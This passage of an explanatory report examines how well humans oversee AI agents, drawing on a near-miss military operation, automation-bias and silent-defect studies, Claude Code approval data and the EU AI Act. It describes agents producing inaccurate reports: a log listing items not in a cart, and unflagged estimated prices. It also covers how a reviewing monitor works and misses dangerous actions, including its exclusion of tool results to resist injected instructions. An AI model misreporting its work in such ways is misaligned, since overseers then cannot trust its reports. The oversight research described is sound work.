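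The US government has not confirmed any of this. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. A Defense Department official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error, but in the passage Raw Story quotes, officials found it and the analyst had written the report.

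The system was a chatbot that answered a question, not an autonomous agent. People chose to write the report, send it and plan an operation, so the case doesn't show what an agent would do alone. It does show that having more people read a report doesn't necessarily make an error more likely to be caught. If the commanders saw only the finished report, they had no evidence beyond what the analyst had, and the familiar format gave them no reason to doubt it. The error was caught when someone asked where the information came from.

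CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They also said that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, the workshop's owner might see a nearly empty shelf but order nothing because the agent hasn't mentioned it.

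*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
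| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

People also defer more to an AI system when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The system's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

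*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics that compared notes from doctors who had a chatbot's assistance with notes from doctors who did not. A statistical test found little difference between the two sets, which suggests that the doctors with the chatbot had not simply adopted its assessments. However, similar notes do not show whether those doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

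### Silent defects and visible failures

For agents, the closest evidence on unnoticed errors comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 experiment with 36 programmers. The researchers gave each programmer six Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that the supplied tests missed, and in the remaining two the tests failed and a comment revealed the problem. The researchers warned the programmers in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

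The participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore reveal little about what they missed. Time spent was a better sign, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

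Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. Feedback or practice may have caused this rise.

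### How often people approve an agent's requests

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high rate does not prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of them.

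To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

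Anthropic sells the product and ran the study to support a change in its default setting. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, so a developer responsible for a company's database might be more careful. Still, the decline within a session fits what many users do outside the study. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and almost half of active command-line users have created a rule that allows practically any command.

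Auto mode does not check data. Its reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the results that tools return. Anthropic left those out so that instructions hidden in a web page could not influence the reviewing model, so it cannot tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it. It would probably allow the order for the wrong bearings, since the owner had asked the agent to buy bearings and the purchase destroys nothing.

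### More review or better review

People who want more human review can point to the ship that officials stopped in time, and to the skilled programmers who caught most of the silent defects, which software had passed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In an earlier test, its reviewing model missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that replacing careful manual review with the model was arguably a step backward.

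The objection to adding approval requests is that each one makes careful review less likely, while the record still shows that a person approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how developers build agents. The user has to pursue a goal, grant permissions, judge accuracy and foresee consequences at the same time. The agent also presents its choice before the user has formed a view, which makes agreement more likely, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

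Better displays have helped less than hoped. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the log.

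In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They correctly assessed 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. The third study then tested a display built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

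Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. In Claude Code, they reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of them may reject a plan because they changed their minds, rather than because it contains a mistake. Approving plans also does little to catch wrong data. In all three of the workshop's bad orders, the plan to restock from the cheaper supplier was sound. A useful approval request would show the values behind the order, such as "30 in stock, according to a note from last week", with a link to the supplier's message.

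All these percentages should be treated with caution because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes, most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. A person who pays for the bearings may check more carefully than a test participant, or less carefully because they are busier.

### How large a sample has to be

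Suppose that 1% of an agent's outputs are wrong. A randomly chosen output is correct with probability 0.99, so n of them are all correct with probability 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one wrong output, this must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.996 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.1

The reviewer therefore needs a sample of 299 outputs, assuming they recognize every error in it. If they recognize an error with probability r, each sampled output reveals one with probability 0.01 × r, which replaces 0.01 in the calculation. The last column below assumes r = 40%, close to the share of silent defects that participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed.

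| Share of outputs that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Sample for a 95% chance of recognizing one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |

If the workshop places one order a week, it needs almost six years to collect 299 orders. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month has enough invoices, but if 100 of them are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain only about three of the errors. Sampling measures how often errors occur and can reveal a pattern, such as one supplier's invoices always being wrong, but it leaves nearly all the individual errors in place.

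Reviewers find more errors per hour if they start with suspicious cases, such as runs flagged by Advani's word-pattern program. They should still spend some of their time on random cases, because a program flags only the kinds of error it was trained to detect.

### When approval is worth the interruption

Sampling comes too late for an action that nobody can undo. For such actions, a person has to check every case beforehand, which is practical only if there are few of them. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, r the probability that the reviewer recognizes this, L the loss from a wrong action and c the cost of one review. Approval pays on average if

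p × r × L > c, or L > c / (p × r)

Suppose a review takes €5 worth of the owner's time, 1% of orders are wrong, and the owner recognizes 40% of the wrong ones. The owner should then review only orders that could lose more than €5 / (0.01 × 0.4) = €1,250. This would include the order that wasted €1,400 on useless bearings, but not the one that lost €70 through the inverted exchange rate.

The threshold rises as attention falls. It would be about €2,900 at the 17% catch rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session, and €10,000 at their 5% rate after many requests. These testers faced a different task, but the drop in their catch rate is still relevant. If the owner has to approve every order for spokes and tape, approval of the expensive orders becomes less valuable too, because the owner will catch fewer errors.

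L is the loss that remains after any repair. If the supplier refunds returned bearings, the loss from a wrong order is only the postage and the delay, and the owner can leave the error to later checks. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, likewise call for stricter controls on irreversible tasks than on writing a draft. Such tasks include making a financial trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider. They add that an organization needs to know how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue.

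Reviewers also need to see the right figure to compare a change against. The Aave update took effect without manual review, but it would have looked harmless to a reviewer who did not see the live rate beside it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these principles legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. An agent that only buys bearings would not normally count as high-risk, and the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

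These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

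Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
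- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

For certain systems that identify people from a distance, such as face recognition systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Warning reviewers about automation bias may also do little by itself, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew the tests were incomplete and still missed most silent defects.

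Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later input. The Act calls these feedback loops. A hiring system that learns from its own past rejections is a clear example. The wording fits less clearly when an agent's model stays fixed and only its memory grows, or when the output is a factual mistake such as "cancelled" for "delayed". Those cases may fall under a broader duty in the same article, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings.
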